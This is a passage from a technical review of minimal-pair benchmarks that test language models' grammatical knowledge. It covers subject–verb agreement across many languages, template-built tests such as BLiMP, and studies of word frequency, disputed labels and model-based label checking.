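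These error rates come from LSTMs. Developers have since replaced those with transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and train them on far more text. The dispute still matters for interpreting failed tests, because a failure shows only that the particular model did not learn the rule. Another model with the same type of network or training might learn it.

### Agreement pairs for 101 languages

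Most early tests covered English or a few other well-studied languages. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) automated the construction of agreement pairs for *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, producing 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. The pairs test agreement between a subject and its verb or participle in number, person or gender.

Two public resources made these tests possible. Universal Dependencies is a collection of 296 treebanks that use one annotation scheme for 168 languages. UniMorph lists word forms with their grammatical features, so software can look up the plural form of "walks", for example. The software searches the treebanks for a noun marked as the subject of a verb, then replaces the verb or its auxiliary with a form that differs in number, person or gender, so that "The boy walks" becomes "The boy walk".

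This swap does not produce an error in every language. In Turkish, a plural subject can take either a plural or a singular verb, and the singular is more common. A model that preferred the singular verb would be right about Turkish and still fail the pair. Jumelet and colleagues therefore estimated from the treebanks how often each kind of verb occurs with each kind of subject:

P(verb is plural | subject is plural, word order)

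In Dutch, this probability is 0.989 when the subject comes first, so agreement is evidently obligatory. In Turkish it is 0.161. The researchers tested statistically whether each probability was above or below 0.9 and dropped the cases that fell clearly below. If a treebank had too few examples to decide, they kept the pairs and marked the agreement as uncertain.

The procedure yielded 1.4 million pairs, most of them easy. The researchers kept at most 100 pairs for each combination of language, type of agreement, direction of change and word order. They sampled pairs with rare verbs, long distances and attractors more heavily, which makes the test harder than an ordinary sample of text.

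Jumelet and colleagues ran the test on 42 language models. The best two, with 70 billion and 27 billion parameters, both averaged 90.2% over all languages and scored about 99% on English. Accuracy was higher for larger models and for languages with more available text. Attractors still reduced the margin by which a model preferred the correct sentence, but distance between subject and verb did not. The margin was also smaller when the whole sentence had a high perplexity or when the correct verb form had more tokens than the incorrect one.

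### How current models do

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, repeated the test with newer open-weight models on 121,305 of these pairs. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 was the most accurate. They tested it both as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and after post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. The table groups languages by how many tokens they have in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text.

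| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 98.9% | 91.8% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 88.2% | 77.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 68.6% | 61.1% |

Base models make few agreement errors in natural sentences in the 45 languages with the most text. They do worst in languages with little text, where accuracy is not far above chance, and the newer models have not closed this gap.

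Some of the low scores may be due to the pairs rather than the models. The test has only 9 pairs for Tupinambá and 12 for Warlpiri, and agreement may be optional in some of the uncertain cases. But this can't explain the result for Northern Sami, which has 2,536 pairs. The best large multilingual model that Jumelet and colleagues tested on it scored 72.5%, while a small model trained only on Northern Sami scored 96.9%. A model with enough exposure to the language can evidently pass. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* reports 14 languages in which one of these small single-language models significantly outperformed every other model. The small models also do well in the major languages, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test "fairly simple", citing their average of 95.8% across European languages.

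Part of the difficulty may be recognising the language from a single sentence. Chen and Jumelet put a short statement of the language before each sentence, such as "This is a sentence in German", written in that language. The Gemma 4 base model's average accuracy over all languages then rose from 85.6% to 88.4%.

The losses after post-training are of a different kind. Gemma 4 lost 14.5% of all pairs after post-training and gained only 2.9%. Of the 43 English pairs it lost, 37 had no attractor. One was "Many details remain to be worked out", where the post-trained model preferred "remains". Some of the loss may come from how Chen and Jumelet presented the sentences, since they gave base models plain text but placed each sentence inside a chat format for post-trained models. However, Jumelet and colleagues had also found lower scores after post-training, and trying different chat formats with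 an earlier Gemma model had not helped.

Attractors also still affect base models, although they now rarely make them prefer the wrong verb. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, measured the effect in eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters, using sentences from a psychology experiment such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed". Without an attractor, the ungrammatical "were" had 7.2 bits more surprisal than "was", making "was" about 150 times as probable. An attractor reduced the gap by 2.3 bits, which still left "was" about 30 times as probable.

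Agreement has become so easy for models in well-resourced languages that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) used it only to check that its method worked. On pairs generated from templates, 19 models averaged 95.1% on subject–verb agreement. The same models scored 15.3% on the vocative, the form of a name that standard Ukrainian requires when addressing someone, because they usually ranked the ordinary form higher. A high score on agreement is therefore weak evidence about other rules, even in the same language.

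### What natural sentences offer and what they can't control

Natural sentences show how a model handles the language people write, including difficulties researchers might not think to construct. Linzen and colleagues found that their network made errors on "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed", perhaps because "drives" can also be a plural noun. It also had trouble with compounds such as "conservation refugees", in which only the second noun determines whether the verb is singular or plural. An unselected sample also shows how often a model fails in practice, which a set of deliberately hard sentences can't show.

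Word frequency is harder to control. In the 2016 sentences, 68% of the subjects were singular, so a network could have reached that accuracy by always choosing the singular. Choosing the more frequent form was correct for 65.9% of the original English sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, well above the 50% expected from random guessing. Nonce sentences remove familiar word combinations but don't fully remove this advantage. In the Hebrew nonce sentences, the more frequent form was still correct 63.1% of the time.

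Test sentences that appear in the training data distort these tests as well as perplexity, because a model that has memorized a natural sentence will assign it a higher probability than the altered version. Nonce sentences avoid this problem, and so does removing the overlap between test and training data, as Gulordava and colleagues did. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a set of Russian pairs made from Wikipedia, news and books, includes a procedure for filtering out sentences that a particular model may have trained on. The procedure requires some way of knowing what the model trained on, and most developers don't publish their training text.

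The most serious limit for studying structure is that hard cases are scarce. Gulordava and colleagues roughly estimated that the constructions in their test each occurred, on average, in about 0.8% of sentences in Hebrew and less often in the other three languages. Only two of their original Italian sentences had three or more attractors, so they could not measure accuracy beyond two attractors. The problem is worse for smaller languages. *UrBLiMP* (2025), a set of Urdu pairs, had to draw on another 735 million tokens of text because a treebank of 7,854 sentences contained too few suitable ones.

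Writing the sentences by hand avoids the shortage. Táboas García and Wanner (2025), in *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models*, tested 25 models on more than 5,000 examples that linguists had written in Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian. In one Spanish sentence, "The volunteers who helped the refugees fell ill", the volunteers are women, so "ill" must be feminine, but the masculine noun for "refugees" comes between the two words as an attractor. To score a model, they divided the probability it gave the correct form by the combined probability of that form and an incorrect one, then averaged the results over the incorrect forms. The best multilingual model, Salamandra, averaged 0.93 across the four languages. On Russian sentences with an attractor before this kind of adjective, it scored 0.52, barely above an even split.

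## Tests made from templates

Researchers who need many hard sentences can generate them from a template, a sentence pattern with slots and a list of words for each slot. Marvin and Linzen used this rule for simple agreement:

- Simple agreement → D MS MV
- D → the
- MS → author, pilot, …
- MV → laughs, smiles, …

The first line sets the order of the determiner, main subject and main verb, and the other lines list the words for each slot. Choosing one word for each slot gives "The author laughs", and changing the verb to the plural gives the ungrammatical version, "The author laugh". Software produces every combination. With ten nouns for people and seven verb phrases, such as "swims" and "is tall", the rule yields 70 pairs with a singular subject, and its plural version yields 70 more. Marvin and Linzen kept separate lists for people and things to avoid sentences like "The apple laughs".

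Longer templates add a second noun and vary its number independently of the subject's. "The farmer near the parent smiles" has four versions because each noun can be singular or plural, and each version is paired with a copy that has the wrong verb form. The template also fixes which noun is the subject, so nobody has to annotate the sentences.

### Three models and human judges

Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 sentence pairs to test agreement, negative polarity items, and reflexives such as "himself", which must match a noun in the same clause. They trained three models on 90 million words of Wikipedia: a 5-gram model, an LSTM with the same settings as Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM, and an LSTM that also learned to predict a detailed grammatical label for each word. They recruited 100 people online to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair, and excluded 16 who made more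 than one error on ten easy pairs.

| Test | 5-gram model | LSTM | LSTM with labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 79% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 50% | 57% | 69% | 85% |
| Agreement across an object relative clause | 50% | 50% | 57% | 85% |
| Agreement inside an object relative clause | 50% | 84% | 89% | 78% |
| Simple reflexive | 50% | 83% | 86% | 96% |
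| Reflexive across a relative clause | 50% | 55% | 56% | 87% |
| Simple polarity item | 6% | 40% | 48% | 98% |
| Polarity item across a relative clause | 60% | 41% | 73% | 81% |

In "The author that the ministers like laughs", "that the ministers like" is called an object relative clause because the author is the object of "like". The LSTM was almost as accurate as people on simple agreement, but when such a clause separated the subject from its verb, the LSTM scored 50% and people scored 85%. Gulordava and colleagues had reported 81% for a similar network on English corpus sentences. Marvin and Linzen thought their sentences were probably harder than any found in a small treebank.

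The LSTM did better than people inside the clause, where "like" must match the adjacent "ministers". Marvin and Linzen suggested that people confuse the two subjects of such a sentence, while an LSTM is misled mainly by nouns close to the verb.

### Attraction errors

The crossed design shows that the LSTM's errors across an object relative clause were systematic, even though its average of 50% looks like guessing. The last two columns of this table give the scores that two simple strategies would produce.

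| Subject | Noun in the clause | LSTM | People | Always choose the singular verb | Match the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 83% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Singular | Plural | 51% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Plural | Singular | 18% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Plural | Plural | 50% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

Both strategies average 50%, and the LSTM's scores are close to halfway between them. This fits a preference for singular verbs combined with attraction errors, in which a model or a person chooses the verb form that matches the attractor instead of the subject. In "The authors that the minister likes laugh", both tendencies favor the wrong verb, "laughs", and the LSTM was right 18% of the time.

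Attraction was stronger across a prepositional phrase. The LSTM scored 8% on sentences like "The author next to the security guards smiles", but at least 98% when both nouns were plural. People also made some attraction errors. However, they scored only 80% when both nouns in the relative-clause sentences were plural, and attraction can't have caused those errors because the nouns matched in number.

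### The polarity test that failed

On simple polarity items, such as the earlier pair "No students have ever lived here" and its partner with "Most", people chose the grammatical sentence 98% of the time, and the 5-gram model did so 6% of the time. A score so far below chance means that something in the pairs consistently favored the ungrammatical sentence. Marvin and Linzen attributed this to the first two words, since "most students" is presumably more frequent than "no students". A 5-gram model can cover the distance from "No" to "ever", but this one had apparently not seen the longer sequences in training and fell back on pairs of words.

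This makes the LSTM's 40% hard to interpret. Its word-by-word probabilities suggested that it distinguished the two sentences at "ever", but the difference there was too small to make up for the one at the start. In the version with a relative clause, word frequency happened to help, because "that the" in the grammatical sentence is more common than "that no" in the other. The 5-gram model scored 60% on that version, although the rule depends on words too far apart to fit in its five-word window.

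An n-gram model is therefore a useful check on the test. A score far from 50%, in either direction, means short word sequences affect the result. A score near 50% is less conclusive because a simple strategy can also average 50% when the design is balanced, as in the table above.

### BLiMP

Marvin and Linzen covered three rules with fewer than 200 vocabulary items. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *BLiMP* to 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, with a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. They labelled each item with its grammatical properties and some aspects of its meaning so that their software could choose, for example, a verb that takes a human subject. The two sentences of a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in one item or only in word order.

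The paradigms fall into 12 groups. The table gives an ungrammatical sentence from each group and orders the groups by the accuracy of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

| Group | Paradigms | Ungrammatical example | 5-gram model | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 70.0% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
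| Irregular verb forms | 2 | Aaron broken the unicycle. | 79.5% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| Ellipsis | 2 | Brad passed one museum and Eva passed several big. | 36.9% | 89.3% | 85.0% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% |
| Control and raising | 5 | There was unable to be a fish escaping. | 68.5% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 71.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
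| Filler–gap dependencies | 7 | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 60.2% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | 64.4% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5% | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| Polarity items | 7 | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5% | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| Islands | 8 | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 72.7% | 84.9% |

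Binding rules determine which noun a pronoun can refer to. An island is a phrase that a question word can't move out of. In the last example, the island is "which bikes", and the sentence is ungrammatical because "which" has moved to the front without "bikes".

Twenty people judged five pairs from each paradigm. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judges chose it 88.6% of the time. A model's score should be compared with the individual figure, since a majority vote removes most careless errors. Warstadt and colleagues had rejected two other paradigms that failed this human check. The judges saw only 0.5% of the collection, which is enough to expose a faulty template but not every odd combination of words. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, count 19 judged pairs in which no more than half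 of the judges chose the intended sentence.

Overall, GPT-2 scored 83.0%, an LSTM 69.8% and the 5-gram model 61.2%. Four versions of GPT-2 with between 117 million and 1.56 billion parameters all scored about 84%, so size made almost no difference. Warstadt and colleagues also compared only the critical word instead of the whole sentence, and got similar results when they averaged over several paradigms.

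A high score on one paradigm can be misleading. GPT-2 scored 97% on pairs built from sentences such as "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad", where replacing "that" with "who" causes the error. It scored 55% on the reverse case, with sentences such as "Nina has learned who most men sound like", where "that" would be wrong. In longer versions of the two tests, the LSTM scored 97% and 14%. A model that prefers "that" regardless of context would pass the first test and fail the second. Many of the 34 test suites of Hu and colleagues require a model to get several related comparisons right at once, so such a preference alone earns no credit.

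### Recent scores and the paradigms that remain hard

Recent BLiMP scores come from open-weight models. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) lists a score of 84.2% for Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model. That is only about one point above the GPT-2 score in *BLiMP*, although Llama-3 70B has about 90 times as many parameters. A small GPT-2 that Renduchintala and Bhatia trained on 100 million tokens scored 74.8%.

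They also list four paradigms on which Llama-3 70B did poorly. The GPT-2 and human scores below come from *BLiMP*.

| Grammatical sentence | How the ungrammatical one differs | GPT-2 | Llama-3 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes. | "Only" moves next to "Karla" | 79% | 63.8% | 72% |
| Each book is there disturbing Margaret. | It begins "There is each book" | 42% | 57.6% | 76% |
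| Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed. | "Spain" moves to the end | 36% | 49.9% | 61% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized. | It ends "who criticized Karen" | 47% | 49.6% | 78% |

Even the grammatical sentences are strange, and people often disagreed with the labels. On the sentences about touring Spain, a model that matched individual judges would score only 61%, so a low score there is weak evidence of missing grammatical knowledge. The gap between Llama-3 and people is much larger for "herself". Rarity may be part of the reason: when Renduchintala and Bhatia added text containing the relevant construction to the small GPT-2's training data, accuracy rose on eight of its nine worst paradigms. (A later section covers experiments of this kind.)

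Other work finds much the same division between easy and hard rules. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of BLiMP scores from 25 papers, reports median accuracies above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for binding, argument structure, polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers and islands. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes a model trained on 100 million words that consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence in nearly a third of the paradigms, including some on islands, polarity items and binding.

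### What templates gain and lose

Templates let researchers produce as many examples of a rare construction as they need, match the two sentences in each pair closely, and vary one property at a time. The breakdown of attraction errors depended on this control. Gulordava and colleagues had too few English corpus sentences for such a breakdown.

Templates can produce unnatural sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" in BLiMP. Warstadt and colleagues argued that this does little harm because both sentences of a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability comes from the grammar. The argument works for agreement, where changing a verb ending leaves the message the same. It is weaker for pairs such as "Danielle visited Irene" and "The eye visited Irene", where the second sentence is wrong because of its meaning. The 5-gram model scored 91% on that paradigm, compared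 with 85% for GPT-2.

Pairs made from the same template share a structure, so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests, and one mistake in the template can affect them all. Results can also depend on the word lists. Marvin and Linzen's plain LSTM always chose correctly between "is" and "are" in simple agreement but scored only 60% on "swims". The LSTM with grammatical labels scored 100% on simple reflexives with "himself" and "themselves" but 49% with "herself", which is less frequent. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) examines this dependence by regenerating all 67 paradigms with words from three frequency ranges.

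### Polarity items in natural sentences

Two test sets from late 2026 avoid fixed templates but keep the n-gram baseline and the human checks. Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, made 12,866 polarity pairs in 33 languages, mostly from treebank sentences. BLiMP's polarity pairs all use "ever", while these cover many different items. The software finds a polarity item and then searches the sentence's grammatical annotation for its licenser, the word or construction that permits it, such as "not" or a question. It then removes or replaces the licenser:

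- "It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore" loses "not".
- "I had hardly ever spoken to him before" gets "easily" in place of "hardly".
- "Have you sent this to congress yet?" becomes a statement beginning "You have".

These sentences are more natural, but the pairs are less closely matched. Deleting "not" makes the ungrammatical sentence shorter, which can raise its probability. In the seven languages with both kinds of pair, multilingual models scored 90.8% on pairs made by deleting the licenser and 93.1% on pairs made by replacing it.

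Güven and colleagues trained a 5-gram model for each language. These models averaged 63.2%, so short word sequences were enough for some of the pairs. The researchers then used the 5-gram results to divide the test in two:

| Model | Pairs the 5-gram model got right | Pairs it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small single-language models (100 MB of text each) | 93.5% | 73.6% |
| Average of 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
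| Gemma-3 27B, the best model | 98.9% | 96.1% |

This division predicted where models made errors better than any other factor Güven and colleagues examined. Familiar word sequences may account for much of the small models' overall scores. Gemma-3 27B can't have relied on them to the same extent, since it was nearly as accurate on the pairs that the 5-gram model got wrong as on the rest.

All 12 multilingual models scored above 98% on the English pairs, including 99.1% for Llama-3.1 70B. The closely related Llama-3 70B scored 63.8% on BLiMP's sentences about doctors and snakes, which also test a polarity item. Most of the English pairs only require the model to detect a missing negation or question. The BLiMP paradigm keeps the licenser, "only", but moves it to a place where it no longer permits "ever". Scores for polarity items therefore depend heavily on which contrast the test uses. They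 also vary by language, with the multilingual models averaging 77.7% on Icelandic.

Native speakers of 17 languages checked samples of up to 30 pairs each. In 61 of 638 judgments (9.6%), they reported that a pair lacked the intended contrast. The share was 30% in English but at most 7% in negative-concord languages such as Polish, where the word for "nobody" requires a negated verb. Some English pairs failed because "anyone" doesn't always need a negation, as in "She talks to anyone". Güven and colleagues dropped the word from the English set and corrected or discarded the other faulty pairs. The 9.6% is not an estimate of the share of faulty pairs in the whole collection, because each sample consisted mostly of pairs on which models had especially strong preferences, right or wrong.

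### Handwritten and generated pairs in Romanian

Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) built *BLiMP-RO* by adapting the list of rules in the English and Dutch versions of BLiMP to Romanian. They wrote about ten pairs by hand for each of 50 phenomena and had 493 after removing flawed ones. They then gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a few examples and had it generate 6,000 more pairs, whereas BLiMP had used templates. Two or three people checked each generated pair, and the researchers kept the 5,942 on which all the checkers agreed.

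At least 50 native speakers judged each handwritten pair, and they chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. By comparison, 20 people judged a small sample of BLiMP. The majority agreed with the label in 487 of the 488 handwritten items that pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Doubtful labels are therefore a less likely explanation for a model's failure on these pairs than for a failure on BLiMP's most disputed paradigms.

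| Model | Handwritten pairs | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram model, 10 million words of video captions | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-2, trained on the same captions | 73% | 72% |
| RoGPT2, a Romanian model | 90% | 94% |
| RoBERT, a Romanian model | 92% | 95% |
| EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model | 82% | 91% |
| Salamandra-7B, a multilingual model | 82% | 90% |

The last four models scored between 94% and 98% on the Romanian part of MultiBLiMP, which tests only agreement. *BLiMP-RO*, which tests a wider range of rules, exposed more errors, again including errors on islands. One paradigm moves a question word out of an adjunct, an optional phrase such as "before kissing Judy" in English. People chose the grammatical sentence 99.4% of the time, RoBERT 76.8% and RoGPT2 52.8%. The two models also did poorly on the placement of short pronouns in negative commands, scoring 60.7% and 66.4% against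 97.6% for people.

The multilingual models did eight or nine points better on the generated pairs than on the handwritten ones. Claude may have written simpler sentences, or the requirement that all checkers agree may have removed difficult ones. Either way, the two sets are not interchangeable measures of how much a model knows. Also using AI models as the checkers would probably raise scores further. In English, Quebec French and Dutch, Tang and Qu found that AI validators tended to reject valid pairs that other language models also got wrong, so removing those pairs made the tests easier.

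## Checks on whether the test items measure grammar

A minimal-pair score depends on the pairs as well as on the model. A model can pass because the researcher happened to choose verbs it handles well, or fail because speakers don't share the researcher's view of which sentence is correct. Using a language model to remove doubtful pairs can introduce another bias. Researchers have measured each of these effects.

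### Agreement with likely and unlikely verbs

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, pointed out that agreement tests built from templates use only a handful of verbs. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model can make verbs in general agree with their subjects, an ability they call systematicity. It also doesn't show how often the model would make agreement errors in its own writing, because the verbs in the test may not be the ones it tends to use. They defined one metric for systematicity and another for how often the model is likely to make these errors.

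Both metrics need a context c, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and a long list of verbs. For each verb v, let v₊ be the form that agrees with the subject and v₋ the form that doesn't. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which P(v₊ | c) is greater than P(v₋ | c). The model-weighted score is:

Σ P(v₊ | c) / Σ [P(v₊ | c) + P(v₋ | c)]

Both sums run over the whole list. The result is the probability that the model produces a correct form, given that it produces one of the listed forms. Researchers then average either score over many contexts.

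The following invented probabilities extend the earlier cabinet example to four verbs.

| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.0300 | is: 0.0100 |
| open | open: 0.0060 | opens: 0.0010 |
| exist | exist: 0.0005 | exists: 0.0010 |
| jingle | jingle: 0.0001 | jingles: 0.0002 |

A test that used only "be" would give this model 100%. The model's equally weighted score is 50%, since it gives the wrong forms of "exist" and "jingle" a higher probability than the correct ones. Its model-weighted score is 0.0366 / 0.0488, or 75%. The two rare verbs hardly affect that figure, and most of the missing 25% comes from the probability of "is". The equally weighted score can also be the higher of the two. If a model gave every correct form 51% of its pair's probability, the equally weighted score would be 100% and the model-weighted score 51%.

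Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 verbs and kept those whose two forms were both single tokens, which left between 980 and 1,265 depending on the model. They put these verbs into contexts from BLiMP and from Marvin and Linzen's templates. They tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT. BERT and RoBERTa predict a blanked-out word from the words on both sides of it. The table shows results for one version of BERT.

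| Construction | Usual test | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Inside a clause such as "the author laughs" in "The pilots said the author laughs" | 89% | 67% | 92% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 93% | 83% | 91% |
| Across an object relative clause | 91% | 88% | 91% |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 90% | 73% | 81% |

The usual test overestimated systematicity in every row. GPT-2 showed the same pattern on the BLiMP pairs, with 91%, 75% and 82%. But some of GPT-2's errors may not be real errors, because it reads only the preceding words. "The officer experience", for example, could begin a correct sentence such as "The officer experience is overwhelming".

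Most errors involved verbs to which the model assigned low probability. Across the models, scores were up to 40% lower on unlikely verbs than on likely ones, although few verbs qualified as very unlikely in any one context. The usual test could also score a model too low. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT gave the incorrect "like" a higher probability than "likes" and scored 0.67 on the three verbs in the template. Its most probable verbs there were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it favored the correct form of all four.

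These figures describe models from 2018 and 2019. In *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models*, Wei and Garrette (2021) found a likely cause by training BERT on text in which they controlled how often 60 verbs appeared. The model applied agreement reliably only to verbs that appeared at least about 100 times in training. When one form of a verb was much more frequent than the other, the model tended to choose the frequent form even where it was wrong.

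### Replacing familiar words with rare ones

Tyrone White and Yuki Arase built *FreqBLiMP* to test whether newer models have the same weakness. They regenerated all 67 BLiMP paradigms three times, each time with 1,000 pairs per paradigm and with nouns, verbs and adjectives from a different frequency range. They left function words and names unchanged. The last column shows the pairs for one paradigm, with the ungrammatical verb in brackets.

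| Words | Occurrences per billion words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 3,200 to 320,000 | Andrea isn't avoided [responded] by Irene. |
| Rare | 250 to 1,600 | All fitters are lauded [toiled] by most laymen. |
| Rarest | 16 to 160 | These enterprisers were lugged [lolled] by the gasman. |

Rare words made both sentences in a pair much less probable. Seven base models with up to 72 billion parameters averaged about 77% accuracy with frequent words, and their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points with the rarest words.

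Smaller, older models depend much more on familiar words. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, sorted existing pairs by the average frequency of their content words. GPT-2 XL scored 96% with frequent words and 71% with rare ones on subject–verb agreement, and 89% and 41% on relative clauses. Sorting existing pairs is less controlled than regenerating them, since the frequent and rare pairs may differ in other ways. Still, the newer models in *FreqBLiMP* did slightly better on subject–verb agreement with the rarest words than with frequent ones.

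The small average decline in the newer models hides large changes in individual paradigms:

| What the pair tests | Example with rare words | Frequent words | Rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which verbs allow a passive | These enterprisers were lugged [lolled] by the gasman. | 80.4% | 65.8% |
| Which noun a reflexive refers to | Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself. [nouns exchanged] | 66.4% | 55.6% |
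| Gender of a reflexive | Every opa isn't slicing himself [itself]. | 97.4% | 90.1% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes [chafe]. | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | The bambinos who are slating the nightie weren't denuding themselves [itself]. | 81.0% | 90.4% |

The paradigms that declined test facts about particular words. To reject "lolled by the gasman", a model must have learned that "loll" takes no object. To choose the right sentence about the songster, it must have learned that a bhikkhuni, a Buddhist nun, is a woman. A model could have learned the general rule for passives or reflexives and still fail these pairs because it hasn't learned the words.

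In the paradigms that improved, the word endings contain the needed information, and rare words remove some misleading cues. One pair with frequent words was "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers" and the same sentence with "have" in place of "has". "Sergeants have" is a plausible sequence, so it makes a model more likely to prefer the wrong verb. In a pair with rare words, the corresponding phrase was "zombis have", which is much less familiar. Local word sequences had also distorted the results of Marvin and Linzen's polarity test.

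White and Arase also tested two other explanations for the overall decline. The first was that rare words split into more tokens, but the decline remained when they compared only pairs with similar token counts. The second was that rare words form less familiar combinations. They looked up combinations of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. Of the combinations with frequent words, 17.7% never occurred in the corpus, compared with 86.3% of those with the rarest, yet average accuracy was only 1.5 points lower for the rarest words. Familiar word combinations therefore can't explain most of these models' success.

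Rare words can also make a pair unclear to people. Three native speakers, who could answer that they couldn't decide, judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms, including eight on which the models' performance had declined and three on which it had not.

| Paradigms | Words | Could not decide | Correct when they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models declined | Frequent | 15.6% | 97.7% |
| Models declined | Rarest | 32.5% | 87.7% |
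| Models stable | Frequent | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Models stable | Rarest | 5.2% | 98.4% |

In the declining paradigms, the judges gave the intended answer only about 59% of the time with the rarest words, counting undecided answers as misses. For more than half of these undecided answers, the judges said they didn't know a word. They found the sentences in the stable paradigms just as unnatural, so unnaturalness alone doesn't explain the low score.

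Unclear pairs therefore caused part of the models' decline. White and Arase measured the decline on the judged pairs by asking the models whether each sentence was acceptable. In the declining paradigms, accuracy fell by 6.7 points between frequent words and the rarest ones. Among pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence, it fell by 4.2 points. The sample is small and each frequency range had different sentences, so the split between unclear pairs and real failures is only approximate.

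### Labels that speakers reject

Speakers may disagree with a label even when the sentences use common words. Tang and Qu checked two collections with published individual judgments, and counted a label as unsupported if at most half the judges chose the intended sentence. Labels were unsupported for 19 of 348 sampled BLiMP pairs (5.5%) and 112 of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French (6.6%). The BLiMP figure may be slightly high for the published test, which has 67 paradigms. The file of judgments lists 70, so it may include pairs from paradigms that Warstadt and colleagues rejected.

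When judges disagree with a label, it doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because acceptability comes in degrees, dialects differ, and judges may misunderstand the task. In one BLiMP pair, half of the judges chose the intended "James is pleasant to flee from" and half chose "James is apt to flee from".

The French pairs in *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) have another source of disagreement, because they come from an official website that advises people in Quebec on correct usage. Twelve native speakers judged every pair, and their agreement with the majority choice ranged from 96.1% on a spelling contrast between verb endings to 69.8% on sentences that end in a preposition. In a sentence meaning "The majority of Pierre's friends are organising a party", the official label marks the plural verb as correct, but half of the speakers chose the singular. A model that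 gives the singular a higher probability there may be following common usage.

Unsupported labels lower the score a model can reach by agreeing with speakers. If 5.5% of BLiMP's labels are unsupported, a model that always made the same choice as most speakers would score about 94.5%, apart from ties. A model that scored 99% would match human judgment less closely. When Tang and Qu dropped the unsupported pairs, the average accuracy of the ten open-weight models they tested, which had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, rose by about two points on each collection.

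### Language models as label checkers

Human judges cost money and can be hard to find for smaller languages, so researchers may want to use a language model instead. Tang and Qu tested this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. Each model checked every pair in two ways, by choosing the more natural sentence and by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5. With ratings, a model flagged a pair if it didn't rate the intended sentence higher than the other one. The three models and two methods made six checkers, and a majority vote of the models' choices served as a seventh.

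The researchers compared these checkers with groups of one, three and five human judges, using the remaining judges' majority as the standard. These are the results for BLiMP:

| Checker | Agreement with the other judges' majority | Share of unsupported labels it caught |
|---|---|---|
| One human judge | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five human judges | 93.4% | 44% |
| Language models choosing a sentence | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |
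| Language models rating sentences | 81.2% to 90.1% | 38% to 52% |

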